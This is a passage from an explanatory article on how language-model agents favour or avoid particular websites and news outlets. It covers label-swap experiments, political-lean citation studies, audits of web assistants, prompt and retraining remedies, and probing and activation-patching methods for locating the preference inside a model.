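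These shifts show that labels matter, but they are well below the typical scores of +15 and −18 for the most frequent sites. The two sets of figures average over different sources, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the share of the preference due to labels. Still, a good part of the measured preference seems to remain when the agent cannot see where an item comes from. Some of that remainder may still be source preference, if a model recognises a site from its house style. The rest presumably reflects real differences between the items.

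The other experiment applies the four-way label swap described earlier to real results. Each pair has one item from a preferred source and one from a dispreferred source, both meeting the same requirements, and the agent must choose exactly one. If it ignored the labels, it would choose each one half the time.

Every model chose items with the preferred label more often in every type of search. For products, the gap between the two labels ranged from 19 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano to 65 for Llama 4 Maverick, which chose the item with the preferred label 82% of the time. The gap was 9 to 21 points for papers and 2.5 to 24 for hotels, where three of the 12 results were not statistically significant. The large figures for products would probably shrink if the agent could select both items.

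Hotel searches produced some of the strongest avoidance in the study, with Facebook as low as −52, but exchanging labels had a smaller effect for hotels than for products. The most likely explanation is that agents avoid Facebook's hotel results mainly because of their content.

### What the list of requirements can miss

The design depends on the judge's list capturing what makes one item better than another. The list could fail to do this in several ways, some of which matter more than others.

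The judge agreed with human annotators on 85% to 89% of individual requirements, about as often as two people agreed with each other. But a match is only reliable if the judge is right about every requirement. With three requirements and 88% agreement on each, the judge and a person would agree on the full set only about 68% of the time, if their disagreements were independent. Many "matched" pairs may therefore be unequal. These errors would mostly add noise, unless they favour particular sites, for example because the judge misreads untidy social media posts.

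Qualities missing from the list of requirements are a bigger problem. In product searches, the frequently appearing sites that most models avoided were YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Instagram and Yahoo, none of which is mainly a shop. A video about a lamp can meet every listed requirement for the lamp and still be useless to someone who wants to buy one. The list didn't require that the page sell the product, presumably because shoppers don't think to say so.

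Song and colleagues also found that sources whose items met more requirements on average tended to have higher preference scores, even though the scores come only from matched pairs. Among the 20 most frequent sources for each model, the correlation was 0.78 for products, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for papers. They suggest that models may have been trained on data with the same pattern and learned to use the source as a shortcut, which they test separately by retraining models. But the same correlation would be expected if sources whose items meet more of the listed requirements also tend to be better in ways the list doesn't cover.

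Exchanging labels answers most of this objection, because the content stays the same whatever the judge missed. But an agent that cannot open the page has to guess what is there, and the address is evidence. Moving a lamp listing from walmart.com to youtube.com changes what a sensible reader would expect to find on the page. In one case that Song and colleagues print, the extracts gave no prices, and the agent chose a shirt from Walmart over one from eBay because Walmart was more likely to sell it for under $50. That is a source preference by the definition used here, since the label decided the choice, but it is also a reasonable guess.

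The label experiments show that source labels change what agents select. They are weaker evidence that agents treat similar sites unfairly, because the results pool preferred and dispreferred sources of all kinds. A better test would swap labels only between sites of the same type, such as Booking.com and Expedia, or Walmart and Target.

### What looks like political bias

News offers a cleaner comparison because many outlets cover the same event. Khan and colleagues took 3,855 events from AllSides, which presents a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each. A model read all three and chose one. The researchers varied the order of the articles and ran the test under three conditions, with the outlets' names hidden, shown, or swapped between two of the articles.

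When outlet names were shown, most of the larger models tended to choose left-leaning or centrist articles over right-leaning ones. But they often selected a right-leaning article when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The models' choices also followed the outlet rankings from Khan and colleagues' controlled tests. The researchers conclude that the preference is largely for the outlets and only partly for what the articles say. Telling the models not to be biased did little to change this preference. Smaller models, which had shown weak preferences among outlets in the controlled tests, also chose more evenly here.

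How a developer would address the bias depends on its cause. If a model were biased against conservative arguments, the developer might look for slanted training examples. But if it treats the New York Times as more reliable than Breitbart, the developer first has to decide whether that preference is justified, and might keep some of it.

Exchanging names still cannot separate the effect of an outlet's politics from that of its reputation for accuracy, because changing the name changes both. Separating them would require comparing well-regarded conservative outlets with poorly regarded progressive ones.

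Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, ran a similar experiment on citations and published exact figures. They collected 1,340 pairs of articles from AllSides, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, each pair about the same event in 2024. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote a question that both articles could answer. Human annotators checked 50 of the questions and found the two articles equally relevant in 94% of cases. Five models then answered the questions, with instructions to cite exactly one article. The measure is:

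citation index = (left citations − right citations) ÷ (left citations + right citations) × 100

An index of 10 means that 55% of the citations went to left-leaning outlets and 45% to right-leaning ones. All five models leaned slightly left when they could see the outlets' names, with indices between 5 and 11.

If names and text each push the index by a fixed amount, the two parts are easy to separate. With the true names, both push in their usual directions. With the names exchanged, the push from the names reverses and the push from the text stays the same. Half the difference between the two results is then the part due to names, and half the sum is the part due to text. The last two columns of this table apply that arithmetic to the figures from Dai and colleagues:

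| Model | Names shown | Names removed | Names exchanged | Due to names | Due to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.8 | 2.1 | −0.7 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 | 1.4 | −4.7 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | 1.2 | −2.8 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.6 | 4.1 | −3.3 | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The part due to text should match the result with names removed. The two agree to within one point for every model, so the simple sum describes these data well.

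Dai and colleagues write that the bias "shifts almost entirely" when the outlet names are swapped, and that the outlet matters more than the content. This fits the three open models but not GPT-4o, which kept more than half its lean without any names and still leaned left after the swap. For GPT-4o-mini, names and text contribute about equally to the lean.

They also argue that outlet names drive the choice because the models classify an article's political side more accurately from the outlet's name than from the text. The models were right 54% to 64% of the time when shown only the text, where chance is 50%, and 81% to nearly 100% of the time when shown only the name. This makes the argument plausible, but a model could favour a style of writing without being able to classify it. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five when shown only the text, was also the one whose citations depended most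 on the text.

The wording of the question had a much larger effect than the outlet names. GPT-4o-mini's index rose to 19.4 when GPT-4o wrote the question from the left-leaning article alone, and fell to −13.1 when GPT-4o used only the right-leaning article. Dai and colleagues report that the names still have an effect with such questions. This is clear for left-leaning questions in all five models. For right-leaning questions, however, exchanging the names moved GPT-4o-mini and Llama towards the left-leaning articles, the opposite of what a general preference for left-leaning outlets would produce. Perhaps those models favour an outlet whose politics seem to match the question.

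### Assistants on the live web

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which sources the model could choose from. When they study a commercial assistant that searches the web, they usually see only the links in its answer.

In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) spent a week in May 2025 auditing three such systems: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since replaced. Every day they asked each system for the ten latest news articles on each of 24 topics, such as the war in Gaza and American tariffs, and compared the links with those in Google News.

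The assistants drew on fewer outlets than Google News, which showed about 20 different outlets per topic over the week, compared with 15 for Gemini, 13 for Claude and 11 for GPT-4o-mini. The difference for Gemini was not statistically significant. Adding a description of the user, such as old or young, left-wing or right-wing, made no significant difference. GPT-4o-mini mostly returned the same links when asked the same questions again.

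On politics, the audit seems to contradict the experiments. GPT-4o-mini, which favoured left-leaning outlets in the citation test, linked to significantly more right-leaning outlets than Google News did. Claude did too, while Gemini leaned slightly left. Both results for GPT-4o-mini can be true because the studies used different baselines. Dai and colleagues offered the model one article from each side, so an even split was neutral. Minici and colleagues compared it with Google News, which may not be evenly split. An earlier audit that they cite found that Google's results lean left, so an assistant could prefer left-leaning outlets and still show more right-leaning ones than Google News.

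The results also depend on how reliability is measured. The outlets Claude linked to were slightly less factual than those in Google News according to Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, but all three assistants linked to more reliable outlets than Google News did according to the list of reliable sources that Wikipedia's editors maintain. Claude also linked unusually often to official bodies and campaign groups, such as the White House and Human Rights Watch. These links take readers straight to the original statement, but it comes from an interested party, so whether they improve a reader's news is a matter of judgement.

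The May 2026 version of the study adds a test of commercial ties. Minici and colleagues listed 68 outlets with publicly known OpenAI partnerships, and found that GPT-4o-mini ranked them higher and gave them a larger share of its links than the other systems did. They say this suggests that partnerships may affect which outlets are prominent. But The Guardian, which announced a partnership with OpenAI in February 2025, was less prominent in the assistants' answers than in Google News.

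Even a strong partner effect would not show that the model prefers partners, because an assistant's links depend on several steps. The model turns the user's request into a search query, a search engine returns some pages, the model picks among them, and the company may filter or rearrange the results at any point. A partnership could give the search engine better access to an outlet's articles, and the model would then cite that outlet more often without favouring it.

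Suppose an outlet provides 30% of the links in Google News but only 10% of an assistant's. The outlet's pages may have made up 10% of the assistant's search results, with the model picking among the results at random. Or they may have made up 30% of the results, with the model skipping most of them. Users would see the same answers in both cases. The model has a source preference only in the second case, so retraining it would be the right remedy only then.

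The search engine may matter. Gemini and Google News are both Google products, and Gemini was the model that most resembled Google News in the kinds of site it linked to. Wikipedia never appeared in Google News, which Minici and colleagues attribute to filtering by the system. However, Dai and colleagues tested six conventional retrieval methods on their pairs of articles, and none leaned more than about three points either way on the citation index. Swapping the outlets' names barely affected them. This suggests that the kind of lean they found in language models need not come from retrieval. But those were research systems ranking short passages, and a commercial search engine's results also depend on which sites it indexes and how much weight it gives their popularity.

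To separate the steps, an auditor needs the full list of results the model received, including those it left out. Song and colleagues had that list because they supplied the search service. Anyone can do the same with a model available to developers, but the result applies only to that model with the auditor's search service. The assistant that the public uses may select from quite different pages.

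## Do instructions, changed inputs or retraining correct a source preference?

Once an auditor has traced a source preference to the model itself, the developer can try to correct it without editing the model's activations. The simplest way is to add an instruction to the prompt. The developer can also change what the items reveal about their sources, or retrain the model on different examples.

### Telling the model what to do

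In the AllSides experiment, a model chose one of three articles about the same event. Khan and colleagues told the models in the prompt not to favour any news source, but this changed their choices little and sometimes increased the share of left-leaning and centrist articles they chose.

Instructions worked better in the second case study, in which models chose among Amazon sellers offering the same product. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when the prompt asked it to put price first. When the prompt put delivery time first, the share of choices going to the fastest seller rose from 53.9% to 69.3%, though price then had less influence on the choice.

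Khan and colleagues see no contradiction, because the first prompt asked models to ignore a preference of their own and the second asked them to weigh something the user cares about. A model can also follow the second prompt by comparing the prices and delivery times listed in the offers, but nothing in a news article shows how much of a model's leaning comes from the outlet's name. Most Amazon sellers are obscure, so the second prompt also had little source preference to overcome.

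In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song and colleagues tested two kinds of instruction on five models. The models chose from pairs of products that met the same requirements, one from a site the model preferred and one from a site it avoided. The shopper's request set a maximum price, but the listings gave no price. One prompt stated that a product's web address "has no relation whatsoever to the product's price". Another stated that the avoided shop usually sells cheap products. In a separate test, the researchers left the prompt unchanged and added the same acceptable price to both listings. The table shows the share of choices that went to the preferred site.

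| Model | No change | Link to price denied | Other shop called cheap | Same price added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 67.7% | 51.7% | 64.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 96.7% | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 83.3% | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 97.7% | 73.9% | 93.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 87.5% | 75.8% | 59.3% |

Denying the link changed the result by at most about one point in either direction. Calling the other shop cheap lowered the preferred site's share by 7 to 23 points.

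But a prompt can counter a belief without removing it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model associates Walmart with low prices, which adds 1.5 to the log-odds of choosing a Walmart product over an eBay one. Erasing the association would remove the 1.5 from every comparison. A prompt that calls eBay cheap leaves the 1.5 in place and adds a second term, say −1.0, in eBay's favour. The choice between these two shops now looks fairer, but Walmart keeps its full advantage over Etsy, and eBay gains an unearned one. If the eBay product is actually more expensive, the prompt pushes the agent towards a worse purchase.

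It is also hard to write an instruction that offsets the preference by the right amount. The same sentence lowered the log-odds of choosing the preferred site by about 0.5 in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.2 in Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-5.4-nano's 51.7% doesn't show that the preference is gone, since the sentence may just happen to be about as strong as that model's preference. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt doesn't remove the cause of the preference, and that a developer has to know in advance which site the model avoids.

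A 50% rate may also be the wrong target. Song and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, but they don't describe swapping the labels in this test, so part of the preferred site's lead may come from better listings. Qwen3.5-27B chose the preferred site's product 96% of the time in this test, compared with 72% in the label swap.

Denial also fails in a very different setting. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports on a Gemma and a Qwen model that answered multiple-choice exam questions after reading a predictor's answer and how often the predictor was right. The predicted answer stayed the same throughout, and only the stated reliability changed. If there are four options and the predictor's errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, Bayes's rule multiplies the odds of the predicted answer, against any other option, by

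accuracy ÷ (error rate ÷ 3)

At 25% accuracy this factor is 1, so the prediction should have no effect. The factor is about 0.16 at 5% and 0.03 at 1%, so the prediction should count against the answer. At 0% it should rule the answer out. Yet both models moved substantially towards the predicted answer at 25% and even at 0%, and they moved further at 1% than at 5%. Perhaps an answer becomes more likely just by appearing in the prompt, regardless of its stated source.

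Asking a model to assess the source works somewhat better than telling it to disregard the source. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984. They then told the model that a particular news site gave some figure, and asked again. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in independently rated reliability, and the figures ranged from a third to three times the true value.

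One study measured whether models changed their answers more for reliable sites, using a rank correlation where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The overall correlation with reliability was 0.03 and the correlation with a site's popularity was 0.07, both tiny. When the prompt asked the model to rate the site's reliability first, the correlation with actual reliability rose to 0.089.

The models' ratings explain why the improvement was so small. They correlated only moderately (0.41) with the independent ratings, so the models rated many sites inaccurately. The size of the models' changes correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, so the models also did not fully use those ratings. Even this correlation may overstate the ratings' influence, because an absurd figure could lead a model both to give the site a low rating and to ignore the figure.

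These models barely distinguish between sites, although other experiments found strong preferences among outlets. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this discrepancy. Ashkinaze and colleagues set a single site against the model's own earlier answer, whereas Khan and colleagues set two outlets against each other. A model can also have strong preferences that correlate poorly with reliability. In the single-site test, a correction would have to make the source matter more. One prompt instructed models to combine their earlier answer with the new evidence in proportion to the site's reliability. This improved the correlation, but the models also abandoned correct answers more often.

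### Hiding the source or filling in the gaps

A developer can also hide the source label from the model. When Song and colleagues hid the sites' names and addresses, the scores of preferred and avoided sites each moved about six points towards zero. But hiding a label discards useful information along with the bias.

Removing source names can make a reader less accurate, as the two outlets from the first worked example show. Suppose each publishes 1,000 reports, of which 900 are true at the better outlet and 600 at the weaker one, and red flags appear in 10% of true reports and 40% of false ones. The better outlet then has 90 true and 40 false reports with red flags, and the weaker one has 60 true and 160 false. A reader who sees the names believes the better outlet's flagged reports, rejects the weaker one's, and judges 250 of the 350 correctly (71%). A reader who doesn't see the names can't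 separate the two groups. Only 43% of all flagged reports are true, so this reader rejects them all and judges 200 correctly (57%).

Hiding the names would help a reader who mistook the weaker outlet for the better one. With the names visible, that reader would believe the weaker outlet, reject the better one, and be right about only 100 of the 350 (29%). So whether to hide labels depends on how well the model judges the sources, and its judgment of the news sites in the study by Ashkinaze and colleagues was mediocre.

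Some tasks require a label showing the document's source. In one part of *The SMeL Test* (2025), a model gets a factual question and a single untrustworthy document that answers it, marked with its web address. The model passes only if it declines to use the document. Without the address, the model would have to judge the document from its text alone.

Adding information avoids this loss. In the shopping test, giving both products the same price lowered the preferred site's share in all five models, by 3 to 28 points. This suggests that the agents had been using the site's reputation to guess the missing price. Their written reasoning supports this. One agent, asked to find a rug for under $350, chose a Home Depot listing over an eBay one partly because Home Depot was "more likely to provide a clear price", although neither extract gave a price.

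Percentage points understate the effect in models that almost always chose the preferred site. Llama 4 Maverick's drop was 7.1 points and Llama 3.1 8B's was 17.7, but both drops are about 1.0 in log-odds.

The price test also helps explain why the denial failed. In Tulu 3 8B, adding the price removed 28 points of the preference, so guesses about price were probably a large part of it. A prompt that stopped the guessing should have had a similar effect, but the denial removed only 0.1 points, which suggests that the model didn't act on it. In Qwen3.5-27B, the missing price accounted for only about three points, so the denial had little to remove. Calling the other shop cheap took 22.5 points from the preferred site in the same model. Removing guesses about price could not explain a drop that large, so the sentence must have given the model a new reason to pick the other shop.

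Filling gaps is possible only when someone has the missing information to hand, and often nobody does. An agent that can open pages, unlike those in this study, could look up the price and would then have less reason to guess from the name.

### Retraining on balanced examples

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to train a model on comparisons. Each example contains a prompt, a better response and a worse one. Training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one than it was in the original model.

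Song and colleagues used DPO to test whether a source preference can arise from training data in which every judgement is correct. They built 5,000 training pairs from real product listings. In each pair, one product met exactly one more requirement than the other, and the preferred response always chose that product. They replaced the real shop names with invented ones, such as Kelto and Varnis. Kelto sold the better product in 20%, 50% or 80% of the pairs, depending on the version of the data.

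They then tested the models on new requests, using products that met the same requirements. Every product appeared under both shop names and in both positions. The researchers trained three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters and repeated the experiment with two more pairs of invented shops. They also ran it with Amazon against eBay, Etsy and AliExpress.

| How often the shop had the better product in training | Invented shop chosen between equal products | Amazon chosen between equal products |
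|---|---|---|
| No training | about 50% | 53.7–62.7% |
| 50% | about 50% | 49.7–51.9% |
| 80% | 70.1–75.1% | 78.0–82.5% |
| 20% | 24.5–28.5% | 17.7–25.3% |

A model that ignores the name picks the same product under either label and scores 50%, while a model that always follows the name scores 100%. A score of 75% therefore means the name determined about half the choices.

The models had learned a true pattern from their training data, in which Kelto had the better product four times out of five. A buyer who finds two products hard to compare could sensibly rely on that record. Relying on it becomes a fault when the record no longer holds, as in the test, or when the buyer could have read the listings instead.

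Song and colleagues make clear that the experiment shows preference training can produce a source preference, but not that it produced the ones in today's commercial agents. Their supporting evidence is that sites whose items meet more requirements tend to have higher preference scores, but the strength of this correlation depends on how many sites they count. For products, it falls from 0.82 among the ten most frequent sites to 0.58 among the top thirty, while for academic papers it rises from 0.49 to 0.71. The training also rewarded a choice given without reasoning, whereas the agents in the main study reasoned before choosing.

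The Amazon result is the more practical one. All three models favoured Amazon at first, and training in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time almost eliminated the preference. But the initial preference was mild, and the researchers tested only the shops they had used in training, so we don't know whether Amazon's advantage over a shop outside the training data, such as Walmart, also shrank. The last row of the table is less reassuring, because it shows that whoever controls the training pairs can turn a model against a well-known shop without mislabelling any comparisons.

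Changing the training data can also make a system worse at its main job. Search systems learn from queries paired with a relevant passage and some irrelevant ones, called negatives. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* reports that the choice of negatives affects how strongly a system favours machine-written text. Using only negatives taken from other queries weakened this bias, but the system then ranked results less well than one trained on negatives that closely resemble a relevant passage. This bias is a response to wording rather than to source labels, so it is only loosely comparable to a preference between shops.

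Training that reduces one kind of deference may leave another in place. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, makes models less likely to agree with whatever a user asserts. Yet seven of the eight models tested still changed 45% to 88% of their initially correct answers when a "verified" source endorsed a false one.

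### Where the preferences come from

The evidence suggests that a model's source preferences come from both pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text, and post-training.

Khan and colleagues found that the rankings did not match how often outlets appear alongside the phrase "journalistic standards", so simple word association in the pretraining text does not seem to explain them. But this rules out only an association with that phrase. A document can mention an outlet next to those words to condemn it, and the counts don't measure how often other writers rely on an outlet's reporting.

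The two models built on the same Llama base differed a lot, so post-training clearly matters. Models from different companies still tended to agree on the order of the outlets. The most likely explanation is that web text supplies most of the associations with famous names, and later training affects how much those associations influence a choice. The invented shops show that later training can also create new associations.

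Models can also learn, during training, which sources to believe. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed this with Pythia, an open model of 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote questions and answers about famous people but replaced the names with random strings. They also wrote separate lines saying who each string stood for, and began every line with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Lines with the first tag were always right and lines with the second were always wrong. For example, if a line with the first tag said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answers about "xyz" fitted Cleopatra.

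In a second stage, the model trained on new lines, each with one of the two tags, without questions or answers. It then answered questions about the new strings. Its answers matched the lines more often when those lines had the reliable tag. Neither tag meant anything before the first stage, so the difference must have come from that stage.

The effect was small but grew with model size, and it weakened when the tags predicted the truth less accurately. But when asked directly which person a string stood for, the model did better on lines with a new tag than on lines with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. It may mean that the model learned to discount the unreliable source more than to trust the reliable one.

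Later findings are mixed. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the model infers a source's reliability by finding the hypothesis that best fits what it has already seen. *Believe It or Not* (2025), however, found little sign that models discount less credible sources in more realistic text. The researchers trained models on invented documents that asserted a false fact, and varied how credible the people and institutions in them appeared. Credibility had no strong effect on what the models came to believe. Directly reinforcing the false fact and keeping the documents consistent mattered more.

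In the earlier experiment, Pythia saw thousands of examples in which the source tag predicted whether a statement was true. In the later study, the models had to rely on what they had already learned about which sources are credible, and their training documents gave them no comparable reason to use it. A model may need to see a source proved right or wrong before the label changes what it learns from the text. Both studies also tested what a model learns from training text, which may differ from how it treats a label in a prompt.

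Developers could show a model where its training text comes from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web address in front of its text during pretraining. This improved models of up to 8 billion parameters, and adding a suitable address to a later prompt could steer their behaviour. Scrambled addresses also worked, which suggests that the main benefit comes from grouping documents by source. A model trained this way has a better chance of learning what kind of text each site publishes, but it may not be better at judging which sites are reliable.

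### Training a model to ignore repetition

Sometimes the aim is to protect a source preference. In the experiments with invented sources, models generally favoured a government record over a social media user, but showing the user's table twice reversed this. Schuster and colleagues first told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence the choice. This weakened the effect of repetition, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original order of sources.

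They then retrained Gemma 3 4B by making it imitate itself. One copy of the model, the teacher, stays fixed. Another copy, the student, has a small set of trainable parameters added to it. Both read a prompt with two conflicting tables. The student also reads a version in which one of the tables appears twice. Training penalises the student for departing from the teacher's answer to the plain version:

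penalty = 0.2 × *D*(teacher on plain, student on plain) + 0.8 × *D*(teacher on plain, student on repeated)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. Suppose the teacher gives answer A a probability of 0.70 on the plain version, and the student gives it 0.40 when the table supporting B appears twice. The divergence is 0.70 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.40) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.60), or about 0.18. If training raises the student's probability to 0.65, the divergence falls to about 0.006. The first term of the penalty keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's.

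The training data consisted of 1,500 conflicts between claims from newspapers and claims from private individuals, and training took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Schuster and colleagues tested the student model on different facts and on types of source absent from the training data. The table gives averages over seven training runs, in percentage points.

| Government table against | Preference for government, before | After | Shift caused by repetition, before | After |
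|---|---|---|---|---|
| A table with no source | 29.6 | 21.5 | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| A social media user | 3.4 | 9.1 | 33.2 | 7.2 |

Training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, and the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preferences. Before training, the government had a 29.6-point lead over the unsourced table, but subtracting the shift caused by repeating the table turns that lead into a deficit of about 16 points. After training, the same calculation leaves the government ahead by about 12 points against the repeated table, and by only about two against a repeated social media user.

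The published results reflect both the retraining and a prompt that asked the model to consider the sources' credibility. That prompt strengthens source preferences by itself, which may be why the government's lead over social media users grew from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

Retraining may also overcorrect. After training, the model treated two users with separate tables more like two users named on a single table. That is an improvement if the second table is a copy, but not if the two users report the date independently. Schuster and colleagues note that deleting duplicates would have worked in their artificial setting. Copies are harder to recognise in real search results, and the researchers do not know whether the training method would work there.

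The method also uses the teacher as its only standard of accuracy, so the student learns to keep the teacher's ranking of sources when a claim appears twice, even if that ranking is wrong.

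## How do researchers locate a source preference inside a model?

A developer can retrain a model without knowing where a source preference arises inside it, but needs to know the location to edit the model's activations. Liao and Cao's study of news screenshots is the most detailed search for such a location. It uses probes, activation patching and sparse autoencoders, which researchers also apply to many other questions about language models.

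### The screenshots and the score

Liao and Cao prepared six articles, on subjects such as a reservoir, a telescope and vaccine storage, and laid out each as a news page for eight real outlets. The top of the page took one of four forms: no masthead, an invented name, the outlet's real name in ordinary lettering, or its real logo with the name hidden. The first two are controls. If an invented name scored as well as Reuters, the model would be responding to the presence of a masthead, whatever the name.

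The score is again the log-odds of Yes over No on the credibility question, averaged over the six articles. The table's last column gives the Media Bias/Fact Check rating, where 0 is best.

| Outlet | Score with name | Score with logo | Website's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | +6.32 | +4.76 | 1.4 |
| Reuters | +5.80 | +6.00 | 0.0 |
| The Guardian | +4.42 | +4.63 | 1.8 |
| BBC | +3.91 | +5.92 | 2.1 |
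| Daily Mail | +1.48 | −0.12 | 7.1 |
| Daily Mirror | +1.06 | +0.94 | 6.0 |
| The Sun | −0.66 | −0.67 | 5.0 |
| National Enquirer | −4.59 | −1.08 | 8.0 |

The scores span 10.91 units with names, a factor of about 55,000 in the odds, and 7.08 units with logos. Liao and Cao conclude that the model responds to an outlet's visual identity as well as to its name. But the BBC's logo consists of its initials, so the model may still be reading a name. Screenshots of seven of the outlets' live websites gave scores spanning 9.25 units, with the outlets in almost the same order.

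The rank correlation between the name scores and the website's ratings is 0.88, but it is based on only eight outlets, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. Most of the correlation comes from the gap between the four trusted outlets and the four tabloids. A model that ranked every trusted outlet above every tabloid, but ordered each group at random, would average 0.76. Agreement among the tabloids is weak. For example, the website rates The Sun best of the four, while the model ranks it third. The study therefore gives good evidence that the model separates trusted outlets from tabloids, but much weaker evidence that it can rank the outlets within each group.

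In this design, the trusted outlets always appear on a broadsheet-style page and the tabloids on a tabloid-style one. This styling has little effect on the scores, but it is easy to detect inside the model, where a researcher could mistake it for credibility.

### What a probe finds

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a property from another model's activations. Liao and Cao recorded Qwen2.5-VL-7B's residual-stream vector after each of its 28 layers, at the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds the results. Training picks the weights so that the total is high for one group of pages and low for the other.

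A probe for distinguishing trusted outlets from tabloids classified every example correctly at every layer, including layer 1. The vector may contain some trace of the outlet's name, and a probe with 3,584 weights can memorize eight names. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model represents an outlet's credibility as early as layer 1.

Researchers check for this with a control task, a method from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They give each outlet a random label and keep it fixed. Reuters and the National Enquirer might both be in group one, and the BBC and The Sun in group two. The groups mean nothing, so a probe can predict them only by learning which outlet got which label. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

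selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

Accuracy averaged 0.64 with random labels, so selectivity was about 0.36 (1.00 − 0.64). Liao and Cao conclude that the first probe used a shortcut, recognising strings of letters, and that its accuracy provides no evidence about where the model represents credibility.

Discarding the probe was right, though memorised names probably don't fully explain its performance. An accuracy of 0.64 is only modestly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The probe also did about as well on outlets left out of its training, whose names it could not have memorised. Page design would explain that result, because all four trusted outlets share one style of page, and a probe that learned to tell the two styles apart would also classify an unfamiliar outlet correctly.

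Control tasks still catch mistakes. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports six cases in which a probe seemed to find an object's colour in a model's activations, with scores of at least 0.82, but a control probe did as well or better each time. Low selectivity does not prove that information is absent, though. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), selectivity was negative for two grammatical measures that depend on the whole sentence, because random labels for words were easier for a probe to memorise than the real answers were to work out.

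Liao and Cao then changed the probe's task. The new one predicts the model's log-odds score, a number, and they always tested it on an outlet missing from its training. They measured its success with R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared distances from the average score)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average every time. It rose sharply through the middle layers and peaked at 0.79 at layer 19.

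Page design alone does not seem to explain this result. A predictor that used only a page's style, and assigned each outlet the average score of the other three outlets in that style, would have an R² of about 0.49 on the eight name scores in the table. The probe did clearly better, so by layer 19 the last position seems to contain information more specific than the page's style.

The peak is harder to interpret. The model computes its score from the vector at the last position after layer 28, so that vector must still contain everything needed to predict the score. If the probe does worse after layer 19, the information is still present but has become harder to learn from a few outlets.

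### Information a model contains and information it uses

A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from the model's activations, but the model may never use that information. For instance, a probe can read the page design from layer 1, yet the design barely changes the answer.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows that a probe can read information that a model hardly uses. In small models trained on sequences of brackets, a probe could read how deeply each bracket was nested, but removing the part of the activations that the probe relied on hardly changed the models' behaviour. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in a larger model, Qwen3 14B. Probes could often recover the category that a word belongs to, but editing the matching directions had only a weak effect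 on the words the model predicted.

Probes were popular early on and gave researchers a long catalogue of what activations contain. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to consider carefully what conclusions these findings support. To find out whether a model uses some information, a researcher has to change that information and see whether the model's answer changes.

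### Copying activations between two pages

Researchers can locate a source preference with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the first prompt and saves an activation, then runs the second prompt with that activation pasted in. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

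For their main experiment, Liao and Cao used pages from the Daily Mail, the donor, and the National Enquirer, the recipient. Both have the tabloid design, and the articles match, so only the name differs. At one layer at a time, they replaced the last-position vector in the National Enquirer run with the one from the Daily Mail run and let the remaining layers finish. They measured how far the score moved towards the donor's:

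T = (patched score − recipient's score) ÷ (donor's score − recipient's score)

The outlets' average scores show how this works. The recipient starts at −4.59 and the donor at +1.48. If patching layer 19 brings the score to −2.34, then

T = (−2.34 + 4.59) ÷ (1.48 + 4.59) = 2.25 ÷ 6.07 = 0.37

This is the transfer they report for layer 19. The last column of the table shows their other results, converted into scores in the same way.

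| Layer patched | Transfer | Score this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | at most 0.01 | about −4.6 |
| 17 | 0.03 | −4.4 |
| 18 | 0.05 | −4.3 |
| 19 | 0.37 | −2.3 |
| 20 | 0.54 | −1.3 |
| 21 | 0.85 | +0.6 |
| 24 | 0.90 | +0.9 |
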